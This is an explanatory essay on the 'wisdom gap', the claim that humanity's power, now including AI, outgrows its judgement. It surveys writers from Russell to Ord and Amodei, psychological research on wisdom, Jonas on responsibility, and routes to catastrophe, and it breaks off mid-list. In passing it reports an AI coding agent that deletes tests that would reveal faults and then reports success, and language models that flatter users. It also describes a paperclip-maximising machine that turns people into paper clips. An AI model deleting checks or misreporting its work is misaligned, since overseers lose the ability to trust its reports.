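# Wisdom, responsibility and AI: must human judgement keep pace with the power of its tools?

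## The claim and who has made it

The wisdom gap is the claimed difference between how much power humanity has and how well it can use that power. Proponents of the idea argue that people have learned to destroy cities, change the climate and build machines that reason, but have not become correspondingly better at deciding what to do with those abilities. The modern form of the idea is about a hundred years old. For most of that time it was mainly about war, especially nuclear war. Since the mid-2010s, more and more of its proponents have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI).

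Power, or capability, here means what a person, an organisation or an AI system can bring about, whatever its aims. Wisdom means good judgement about which ends to pursue and how to act under uncertainty, including a sense of the limits of one's own knowledge. Psychologists have tried to define wisdom more exactly, but most people who make the claim use the word loosely and mean different things by it.

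The claim has three parts, which people usually state together, though someone could accept one and reject another. The descriptive part is that power grows faster than wisdom. This compares two rates of growth, so it can be true even if people are getting wiser.

The causal claim is that the gap between human judgement and the power of our tools produces catastrophe, and that power by itself does not. On this view, a nuclear arsenal would be fairly safe if governments were careful enough, but they are not. Someone who thinks certain technologies are too dangerous for anyone to hold, because even careful people have accidents, can agree that the gap exists and still reject the causal claim.

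The claim also includes a prescription, which is that wisdom must catch up or capability must wait until it does. The first option calls for policies such as better education or better international bodies, which do nothing directly to slow a technology down. The second calls for measures such as a moratorium, which does not make anybody wiser. Most of the writers cited below want wisdom to catch up, and several of them think that waiting is impossible.

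### Missing virtue: Russell, Bradley and Francis

Bertrand Russell made an early statement of the claim in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), two decades before the atomic bomb. He was replying to *Daedalus*, in which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had painted an attractive picture of a future where scientific discoveries make people happier. Russell wrote that long experience of statesmen and governments had made him sceptical. He argued that science lets those in power carry out their purposes more fully, which is a gain if the purposes are good, but he thought that in his own day they were mainly bad.

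Russell explained the trouble with an analogy from biology. A species in a stable environment has appetites that fit its conditions. Wolves need a strong hunger because food is hard to get, but dogs have inherited that hunger and overeat if their owners let them. Science has changed human conditions just as abruptly, and Russell thought the instincts for power and rivalry now lead people to fight too much, as dogs eat too much. He thought people lack self-control and what he called the heart, meaning the sum of their kindly impulses, and he saw no easy way to supply them. He imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them to make them benevolent, but pointed out that the physiologists would need the injection themselves before they would want to do this.

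Russell also blamed almost all the harm done by science on industry's having organised each nation but not the world. His only solid hope was that one group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world, and that its rule would slowly develop into an orderly world government. He expected such a government to be cruel at first, and he was not sure that it would be better than the collapse of civilisation.

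After Hiroshima the idea became common, and soldiers took it up too. On 10 November 1948, General Omar Bradley, chief of staff of the United States Army, told the Boston Chamber of Commerce in his *Armistice Day Address* (1948), "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants." A few weeks later, The Spectator (1948) remarked that people had said something like this before, perhaps often, but not always with the same authority.

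Bradley's complaint was religious. He said the world had too few men of God and had solved the mystery of the atom while rejecting the Sermon on the Mount. But his practical remedy was an international institution to control atomic weapons. The United States had offered to give the United Nations the secret of the bomb if other countries accepted worldwide inspection, and the offer had failed. Bradley told those who valued secrecy and national sovereignty more than atomic control that giving up both was a small sacrifice for peace.

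The fullest religious version of the claim is in *Laudato Si* (Francis, 2015), an encyclical, which is a formal letter from a pope to the Church and often to the wider public. *Laudato Si* is mainly about the environment, but Francis began his account of the causes of environmental damage with power in general. Humanity has never had such power over itself, he wrote, "yet nothing ensures that it will be used wisely". In the next paragraph, number 105, he explicitly compared the rates of change, writing that technology has developed immensely but human responsibility, values and conscience have not developed with it.

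Francis took much of this from Romano Guardini, a Catholic theologian whose book *Das Ende der Neuzeit* (*The End of the Modern World*) appeared in 1950. Roberts, in a talk on Guardini's influence, counts eight citations of the book in the letter. One is the remark that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". Guardini meant that people justify the use of power as necessary, because it is useful or because security requires it, and so never treat it as a choice for which somebody is responsible.

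Francis thought society lacked a sound ethics, and a culture and spirituality that could set limits and teach self-restraint. He granted that some mechanisms of control exist but called them superficial. He also doubted that law alone would be enough, because in a corrupt culture people see laws as arbitrary impositions or obstacles to get around. He was wary of speaking about "humanity's" power, because in practice the power belongs to those with the knowledge and money to use it. He thought it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to have it. Unlike most others who have made the claim, he asked for a slower pace, though he added that nobody was proposing a return to the Stone Age.

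### Missing foresight and coordination: from Sagan to Ord

The American astronomer Carl Sagan put less weight on virtue and more on how long people take to understand a technology's dangers. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he listed technologies with the dates when people recognised their harms. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists did not discover that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. A worldwide ban began to take effect about fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but by Sagan's reckoning nobody understood the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983, when he and his colleagues worked out that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the planet. He asked whether similar dangers, perhaps worse ones, were already on their way.

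Sagan set this in a story about planets in general. A species discovers science and quickly gains the means to alter its world. Some civilisations set limits and pass safely through what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. Later writers use his phrase for a more specific hypothesis, that existential risk (the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. They most often quote his diagnosis that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". By wisdom he meant "consideration and foresight" of a degree nobody had needed before.

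Sagan also considered whether people should give up advanced technology for a simple farming life, and argued against it. An elite would have to suppress new knowledge, it would need great powers to do so and would probably abuse them, and competition would eventually bring the technology back. Returning to hunting and gathering would limit the world's population to a few tens of millions at most and leave it with no defence against an asteroid. Sagan called instead for changes in government, industry, ethics, economics and religion, and for settlements on other planets in case those changes failed.

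The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known image for AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage quoted at the top of *Urgent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he compares humans, whose conduct he considers immature, to "small children playing with a bomb". The bomb is the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors very fast.

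Two years later, *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016) argued that the gap should matter more now than it used to. It described a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that wisdom had always lagged and that this had usually been tolerable. People invented fire and then fire extinguishers; they invented the car and then seat belts and driving schools. Each time they learned from accidents that most people survived. A first serious mistake with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or very capable AI may leave no chance to learn from it, so people need the wisdom to manage these technologies beforehand.

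Tegmark also asked why intelligent people manage technology so badly, and he blamed their incentives. Following the programmer and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, he described the problem as a bad Nash equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if they all changed together. One of his examples is overfishing, where a crew that holds back merely leaves the fish to others. This can happen without anyone being wicked or even short-sighted, because there are no laws and economic rules that make cooperation the sensible choice. Tegmark expected much of the necessary wisdom to come from the social sciences, alongside technical research on keeping AI beneficial.

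The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the most developed version of the claim. In *The Precipice* (2020), he writes that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He thinks humanity lacks maturity, foresight, and coordination across countries and generations. Foresight matters because extinction allows no second attempt, a point Tegmark also makes with his example of seat belts.

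Ord's best guess is that existential risk was about one in a hundred over the whole twentieth century and is about one in six over the twenty-first. He treats both estimates as open to revision, and expects the risk to be higher in each later century if power keeps outgrowing wisdom. No species survives many centuries of such risk, so humanity will die out unless people reduce it.

Ord also states outright the causal claim that the problem is "not so much an excess of technology as a lack of wisdom". He argues that without technology, a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact would eventually finish humanity. In support of the claim, he cites Barack Obama, who warned while president that technological progress can doom us unless human institutions make equal progress. Ord treats Obama's point about institutions as the same idea as Sagan's earlier point about wisdom.

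In his talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (2020), Ord compared humanity to an adolescent. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000. On the scale of a single human life, humanity is in its teens and a four-year election cycle lasts only a few hours. Politicians who look three elections ahead would be planning for the rest of the day. Ord also describes prudence and patience as civilisational virtues, which a whole species might have or lack. He still thinks humanity will probably survive.

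### The claim applied to AI in 2026

Three statements from 2026 brought the claim to a much wider public, and two of them came from inside one AI company. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He opens his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield it.

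The power he means is an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought this might be only one or two years away. When he wrote, AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He cited an estimate from the evaluation group METR that the best models could do about four hours of a person's work with 50% reliability. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also settled long-open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof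 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026).

Amodei thinks the shortage is mainly in institutions and their ability to restrain themselves. He argues that AI is worth so much, trillions of dollars a year, that even simple safety measures struggle to get through politics. He rejects waiting because if one company stopped, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He thinks a slight slowdown is the most that is possible. Democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years, and use part of it to build AI more carefully, with common legal rules for their own companies. In his closing pages, though, he says that the outcome depends on humanity's character and determination, which is closer to Bradley's view than to Tegmark's.

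A few weeks later one of his employees, Mrinank Sharma, resigned. In *Why I Left Anthropic* (February 2026), Sharma published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. At Anthropic he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. He wrote that humanity seems to be nearing a threshold at which "our wisdom must grow in equal measure to our capacity to affect the world". He was referring to a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

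Sharma describes people knowing what they value and still not acting on it, a failing distinct from ignorance or bad incentives, though pressure contributes to it. He had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions in himself, in society at large, and at Anthropic, where he said staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter contains no examples, but he mentioned internal documents that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing. He planned to write, work with groups and communities, and perhaps study poetry.

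The third statement was the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", published on 25 May. Leo had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of workers in the industrial age. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026) reports that Leo told a group of AI scientists that month that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that institutions, especially international ones, are now needed to put them into practice. Eleven years earlier, Francis had thought that the ethics was missing as well and that the institutions were superficial.

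## How wisdom, responsibility and leadership differ from intelligence

The idea of a wisdom gap only makes sense if wisdom differs from intelligence, which is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. If they were the same, the gap would close as people, or the AI systems they consult, became more intelligent. People who describe the gap do not usually attribute it to a shortage of clever people, and Tegmark asked why intelligent people manage technology so badly.

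### What philosophers and psychologists mean by wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separated practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find the means to whatever goal one has. He thought cleverness was praiseworthy only if the goal was good, and otherwise villainy. A practically wise person must be clever and also aim at what is good. Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry without being practically wise, because practical wisdom requires experience of particular cases.

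The review *Intelligence and Moral Development* divides practical wisdom into noticing what is ethically at stake, thinking of several possible responses, and carrying out the one that seems best. Practical wisdom therefore takes more than knowing the moral rules. For example, someone who firmly believes that lying is wrong may still fail to notice that their remark has misled a friend. Psychologists have recently built a test of practical wisdom along these lines, but most existing data come from other measures.

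The best-known of those comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, treat wisdom as a kind of expertise, like expertise in chess, except that the problems are ill-defined and have no agreed answers. Its subject is how to plan, manage and understand a good life. They judge it by five criteria:

- factual knowledge about life, such as how people develop and what they need from one another
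- procedural knowledge, such as how to give advice or weigh conflicting goals
- attention to context, which means seeing a problem in the setting of a whole life, a culture and a historical period
- tolerance of other people's values, without treating all values as equally good
- recognising and managing uncertainty

Experts of every kind need factual and procedural knowledge. Baltes and Staudinger regard the other criteria as specific to wisdom.

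The American psychologist Robert Sternberg made morality part of the definition of wisdom. In his balance theory, wisdom is the use of tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up from experience, to achieve a common good. This requires balancing one's own interests against those of other people and of larger bodies such as a community. A confidence trickster may have plenty of tacit knowledge about people, but he is not wise by this definition. Baltes and Staudinger thought Sternberg's theory was similar to their own, though they described his as largely theoretical.

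By 2019 there were almost as many definitions of wisdom as research teams, and a group led by Igor Grossmann tried to agree on one. They surveyed people working on the subject and then met to discuss the results. *Wisdom in the digital age* describes the outcome, the "common wisdom model", as having two components. The moral component is the desire to balance one's own interests with other people's, to find the truth, and to treat outsiders as fellow human beings. The other is a form of metacognition, or judging one's own thinking, that includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, considering several points of view, and fitting the solution to the situation.

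There is some evidence that this way of thinking makes people more accurate. *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* cites research on geopolitical forecasting in which people who combined general ideas with the details of a case did better than people who relied on general ideas alone. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, the wisdom researcher Judith Glück was surprised that the group behind the common model had not reviewed the definitions already in print, since theirs was quite close to Sternberg's. A survey of experts can also establish only how they use a word, not that moral concern and good metacognition usually occur in the same people.

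Wisdom tests measure reasoning better than morality. In Grossmann's test, people read a newspaper article about a social conflict, or a letter to an advice column, then predict how the conflict will develop and explain why. Trained coders score the answers for attention to other people's perspectives, flexibility, awareness of change and uncertainty, and interest in compromise and resolution. They do not directly score whether the person cares about anyone involved. Baltes and Staudinger admitted a similar weakness in the Berlin test. They had assumed that concern for other people's well-being would show up under all five criteria, and by 2000 they were considering whether to score it separately.

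### One test question and how researchers score it

One of the Berlin problems begins, "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away." The person taking the test must think aloud about what she or someone advising her should consider and do. Researchers record and transcribe the answer.

Baltes and Staudinger give shortened versions of a poor answer and a good one. In the poor answer, the speaker says that marrying at 15 would be utterly wrong, that someone has to tell the girl it is impossible, and that "this is just a crazy idea". In the good answer, the speaker also thinks marriage is generally bad for a 15-year-old, but considers exceptions. The girl might be terminally ill or have just lost her parents, or she might live in another culture or century and have grown up with different values. The speaker adds that whoever talks to her should think about how to do it and about her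 emotional state.

Both speakers disapprove, and their marks depend on what else they consider. The girl's possible illness or bereavement counts as context. The remark about her upbringing shows tolerance of other values, and the advice about how to talk to her is procedural knowledge. The speaker also allows for uncertainty by recognising that the usual case has exceptions.

In *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997) gave three such problems to 125 adults from the Berlin area, which produced 375 transcripts. Ten trained raters each marked every transcript on a single criterion, from 1 to 7, according to how close it came to an ideal answer. The Berlin group generally calls an answer wise only if it gets a high mark, for example above 5, on every criterion. An answer with four marks of 6 and a 4 for uncertainty would average 5.6 but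 would not qualify. Few people come close to this standard. Clinical psychologists, who deal with such problems for a living, averaged 3.8.

Because psychologists designed the test and do well on it, the Berlin researchers checked whether it favoured them. They asked a panel without psychologists to nominate public figures they considered wise. The 21 people finally chosen, none of them a psychologist, did at least as well as the clinicians. Untrained readers also largely agreed with the trained raters about which answers were wise. However, trained raters agree with each other more on some criteria than on others. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, found that the two raters' marks correlated at 0.72 for procedural knowledge but only 0.47 for attention to context.

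A more serious problem is that the test measures how people talk about a stranger. Baltes and Staudinger acknowledged that they had no evidence on whether high scorers manage their own lives better. Someone who gives a blunt "no" in the laboratory might handle a real 15-year-old very well.

### How closely wisdom follows intelligence

The largest comparison, *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023), is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It collected 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 groups of participants. A correlation of 0 means that people's scores on one test don't help predict their scores on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict them perfectly. Some of the studies measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and others measured crystallised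 intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary.

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All wisdom measures, all intelligence tests | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Wisdom tests that raters mark | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Wisdom questionnaires about oneself | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Berlin test | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Grossmann's test | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
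| All wisdom measures, fluid intelligence | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| All wisdom measures, crystallised intelligence | 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.28 |

These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for, so intelligence accounts for about 1% of the differences between people in wisdom overall and about 5% on the Berlin test.

The questionnaires ask people to rate themselves, and Dong and colleagues point out that foolish people may give themselves high marks because they cannot see their own limitations. The tests scored by raters are therefore better evidence. However, wisdom measures usually correlate with each other at only 0.20 to 0.40, which is low for tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. The Berlin test is about as closely related to intelligence as some wisdom measures are to one another. A weak correlation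 between wisdom and intelligence may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of measuring wisdom. It would also fit a threshold effect, in which people need a certain amount of intelligence to be wise but gain little wisdom from having more.

Staudinger and colleagues found a somewhat stronger connection in their sample. Wisdom scores correlated at 0.29 with a test of completing abstract patterns and at 0.34 with vocabulary. All four of their intelligence tests together accounted for 16% of the differences in wisdom. After allowing for personality, creativity and thinking style, intelligence alone accounted for 2%. That figure probably understates the importance of intelligence, since intelligence surely helps people do well on creativity tests. Even after the researchers accounted for all 33 of their measures, a person's answers to two of the wisdom problems still helped to predict the answer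 to the third, explaining a further 19% of the variation on average. The test therefore seems to measure something real that ordinary tests of intelligence and personality miss.

Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation between wisdom and age (0.04). Openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas, has an overall correlation of 0.29 with wisdom, which is stronger than that of intelligence. On tests scored by raters, however, the difference almost disappears (0.18 for openness and 0.15 for intelligence).

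Research on bias shows more directly how intelligent people can judge badly. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, reviews work on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's own side. In one of their experiments, American students read that a car was unusually likely to kill the occupants of other vehicles in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Across many experiments of this kind, the more intelligent participants showed about as much bias as the rest, so being good at reasoning evidently does not give people the habit of using it to challenge their own position.

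People also reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross named this pattern after the biblical king who gave others excellent advice but managed his own affairs badly. They asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Those thinking about the friend were more likely to recognise the limits of their knowledge, look for compromise and consider other perspectives. The researchers assigned the situations at random, so a difference in intelligence is very unlikely to explain the result. People in their sixties and seventies showed the same pattern as younger adults. The difference disappeared when participants pictured their own problem from an outsider's point of view, which is relevant to whether wisdom can be trained.

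Some psychologists therefore distinguish between general wisdom, about life and other people, and personal wisdom, about oneself, as *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* explains. The distinction matters for anyone hoping to find wise rulers or executives with a test like the Berlin one, because the test asks about other people's troubles, while leaders mostly have to decide matters in which they have a stake.

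### Whether wisdom is just intelligence with a longer view

A sceptic can accept all these findings and reply that intelligence tests are too narrow. On this view, wisdom is just intelligence with enough time and information. Someone who thinks far enough ahead will see that cheating customers ruins a business, that today's enemies may be needed as allies in ten years, and that some losses are permanent. Most of the Berlin criteria concern knowledge and uncertainty, and a stronger reasoner should handle both better.

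Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis in *Architectural Wisdom* (2026). He grants that it has some force, because more intelligent systems do on average cope better with long time spans and with effects on other people. But he thinks wisdom differs in kind from intelligence, because it involves judging whether a goal is worth pursuing and within what limits, rather than working out how best to reach it. He wants a system to settle, before it acts, how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses to treat as irreversible. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Positive Alignment*, writing that AI systems can follow rules narrowly "without being wise or judicious".

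Chang's opening examples do not settle whether wisdom differs from intelligence. In one, a patient keeps taking painkillers for a bad back and never finds out what is wrong with it. In the other, an AI coding agent told to clean up a software project deletes files that were in the way, including the tests that would have revealed faults in the program, and reports success. A sceptic can say that both were short-sighted, and that a more intelligent patient or agent would have foreseen the damage. Chang himself says that the painkiller strategy lacks a long enough horizon.

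His better argument comes from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in *Superintelligence*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips. It could plan millions of years ahead, predict human behaviour accurately and understand that extinction is irreversible. It would still turn everything it could reach, including people, into paper clips. This machine has the long horizon and the good information, but it is not wise on any of the accounts above, and Aristotle would have called it clever instead.

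The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Some philosophers, following Kant, hold that a fully rational being would recognise moral duties and act on them, and they could say that the paper-clip machine lacks part of reason. Bostrom answers that his orthogonality thesis is about intelligence in a narrower sense, not rationality. A machine with only this narrower intelligence would be no less dangerous. Chang argues too hastily when he writes that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and that it is not false. This will not persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis.

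Even if Bostrom is right, his thesis only concerns what is possible. Intelligence and wisdom could be logically independent and still be closely linked in practice, just as tall people usually weigh more even though a tall person can be very light. Among human adults the link looks weak, as far as the tests can be trusted. In AI systems it will depend on how developers train them, and we can't predict it from the human figures.

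Chang tries to fill this gap with evidence from current language models. He notes that they have become much more capable in three years but still flatter their users, make things up and use software tools unsafely. This is good evidence that greater capability does not automatically remove such faults. But to tell how closely capability and good judgement are related, we would need to know whether the faults had become rarer, and by how much. Chang concedes that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence is blurred, and that a system trained on records of human deliberation may acquire ways of reasoning that look wise. He also proposes building wisdom into machines as a separate component.

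The sceptic is probably right about part of wisdom. Better reasoning should help an agent judge how sure to be and notice which facts are missing. Choosing goals is different, because no amount of skill in prediction is enough to determine what an agent will care about.

### Responsibility

The paper-clip machine would have accurate information about its effects on people, but it would lack responsibility, which means treating the effects of one's power on others as one's own concern and being answerable for them. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas wrote the best-known modern treatment of this idea, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984).

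Jonas argued that older systems of ethics assumed that actions have short reach. They covered how to treat neighbours, fellow citizens and others living at the same time. A decent person with ordinary knowledge could see what an action would do, and nature seemed too big for anyone to damage seriously. Modern technology has changed this because its effects spread across the world and far into the future, they accumulate, and some cannot be undone.

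Jonas thought people acquire new duties as their power grows. Nobody in the ancient world could be responsible for the climate, since nobody could alter it. Once people can harm something vulnerable, they become responsible for it. Future generations are vulnerable, but they cannot complain, bargain or return a favour, so an ethics based on mutual rights and obligations has trouble including them. He took a parent's responsibility for a newborn as his model, because the baby's claim on its parents does not depend on anything it can do for them. His central rule is that people should act so that the effects of what they do are compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth.

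When actions have far-reaching effects, people also have a duty to find out what those effects will be. Their power to act now exceeds their ability to predict the results, so they also have a duty to admit how little they know. Jonas concluded that when the stakes are this high, decision-makers should give more weight to a gloomy forecast than to a hopeful one. But holding back can be disastrous too. A society that rejects a technology because of the worst forecast may go without a vaccine or a source of clean energy that it badly needs.

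Jonas distinguished this kind of responsibility from legal accountability, which is mostly about who caused a past harm and who should pay for it or go to prison. The responsibility he cared about is for the future of whatever depends on a person's power. In his example, a gambler who bets his own fortune is merely reckless, and one who bets somebody else's money is a criminal. But a gambler with a family to support is irresponsible even if the money is legally his, and even if he wins.

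The law can miss a serious harm because the victims are not born yet, because thousands of companies each contributed a little, or because no statute covers a new product. It can also hold people liable for accidents they took every care to avoid. Accountability is still useful because it gives careless people a reason to be careful. But a company that does only what its lawyers require is accountable and may still not be responsible in Jonas's sense.

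Responsibility also differs from wisdom. A conscientious official may still choose a policy that harms the public, and one shrewd enough to foresee the harm may not care.

### Leadership

Leadership is the ability to get a group to act on a judgement, whether the judgement is good or bad. Napoleon was exceptionally good at this, and few people have thought him unintelligent. In 1811 Armand de Caulaincourt, just back from serving as his ambassador in St Petersburg, spent hours warning him against a war with Russia. He reported that the tsar would retreat and rely on distance and the winter to defeat the French. Napoleon went ahead the following year, hoping to force Russia back into his trade blockade against Britain. More than 400,000 men followed him. He reached Moscow, the tsar refused to negotiate, and by the end of the year most of the army had died, deserted or been captured. A less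 gifted leader with the same plan would probably have done less damage, because fewer people would have gone with him.

Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, argue that features of wise reasoning, such as intellectual humility and attention to other viewpoints, make for better leadership. But wise people may not be especially keen to lead. *Wisdom and value orientations* reports that people with higher scores on two of six wisdom measures attached less importance to power. The other four measures showed no clear connection, so this is only tentative evidence.

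William Stewart uses the word leadership differently, to mean being fit to take charge. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that this requires feeling, so AI systems could surpass people at almost everything and still not deserve to lead. The human central nervous system lets people feel pain, fear, grief and love. Stewart thinks only a creature with such feelings can fully understand what its actions do to others, and that a lasting ethics depends on this understanding. In his view, people know that murder is wrong because of how they feel when they think about what the victim went through. He expects that an AI system might behave lovingly for as long as it calculated that it should, and might stop as soon as the result changed. He rejects the suggestion that a perfect imitation of empathy would be good enough, since psychopaths can imitate empathy too and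 are particularly dangerous because of it.

The comparison with psychopaths weakens Stewart's argument. Psychopaths have central nervous systems and can feel pain, as Napoleon did, so neither guarantees concern for others. Stewart also admits that one can easily argue humanity has run the world poorly so far. At most, then, feeling is one of several things a good leader needs. Whether it is necessary depends on his claim that nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system, which he asserts more than he argues for.

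Jonas gave feeling a more limited role. He thought reason has to establish that people have a duty, but that they will not act on it unless they also feel responsible. On this view, a leader who felt nothing might correctly work out what they ought to do but have no motive to do it.

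## How power without better judgement is supposed to lead to disaster

Napoleon's decision to invade Russia led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, but France and Russia both survived it, and later generals could study what had gone wrong. People who worry about the wisdom gap expect some future mistakes to be too large to recover from. They describe three main ways growing power could turn ordinary bad judgement into catastrophe. A mistake may leave nobody able to learn from it, dangerous abilities may spread to too many people, and competition may lead even careful people to take risks. All three can happen together, but better judgement would help with some more than others.

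### Losing the chance to learn from mistakes

In Tegmark's examples, people learned from accidents with fire and cars. Learning this way is slow and harmful, but people can do it without being especially wise in advance, as long as most of them survive each accident and have time to act on the lesson before the next one.

Institutions pick up much of their good sense from past problems. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that they adapt and take steps to stop those problems from recurring. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no efficient way of catching pollution, but today they are more likely to regulate such a product. Institutions learn little from very rare disasters, however, because memories fade between them. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When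 critics asked what would happen if a virus escaped, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods that scientists had developed for ordinary research problems.

Even a small yearly risk of an irreversible mistake becomes large over time. Suppose humanity has a constant 1% chance each year of making an error it cannot recover from. Its chance of getting through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of disaster. To reduce that to 10%, people would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1%. They might not realise they needed to, since even at 1% a year there is an even chance that nothing goes wrong for the first 69 years.

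The number of people who can make the error matters as much as how careful they are. If the 1% annual risk comes from a single government, and that government halves its error rate, the risk over the century falls from 63% to 39%. But if three more governments acquire the same technology, each also with a 0.5% chance of error a year, the combined risk rises to about 2% a year and 87% over the century, even though every government is twice as careful as the first one was originally.

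Nobody has measured these rates, and the argument relies heavily on the assumption that they stay constant. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total risk can stay low for ever, so much depends on whether safety catches up with power.

Nuclear weapons scientists made one serious miscalculation and could have made a worse one. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at the most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned the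 people of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could correct their mistake about lithium, and Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), remarks that we may count it as lucky that they got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere.

The argument is weaker for AI systems that developers can test before release, and most AI failures so far have been small enough to study. Trial and error would fail only if the dangerous kind of failure first appeared when a system was already powerful, or looked too unlike the small failures for people to recognise it in advance. In a later article, NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, Tegmark compares AI safety research to the work of the Apollo programme's leaders, who thought through everything that could go wrong on the way to the moon. The comparison is good in some ways,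 but Apollo also involved trial and error. After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it.

### Dangerous power in many hands

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck rather than by being particularly careful or wise.

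Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard would have struggled to persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the excluded students would have tried to guess the reason. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's metal. Sooner or later people would have started destroying cities, whether out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

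From this he builds the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
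- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
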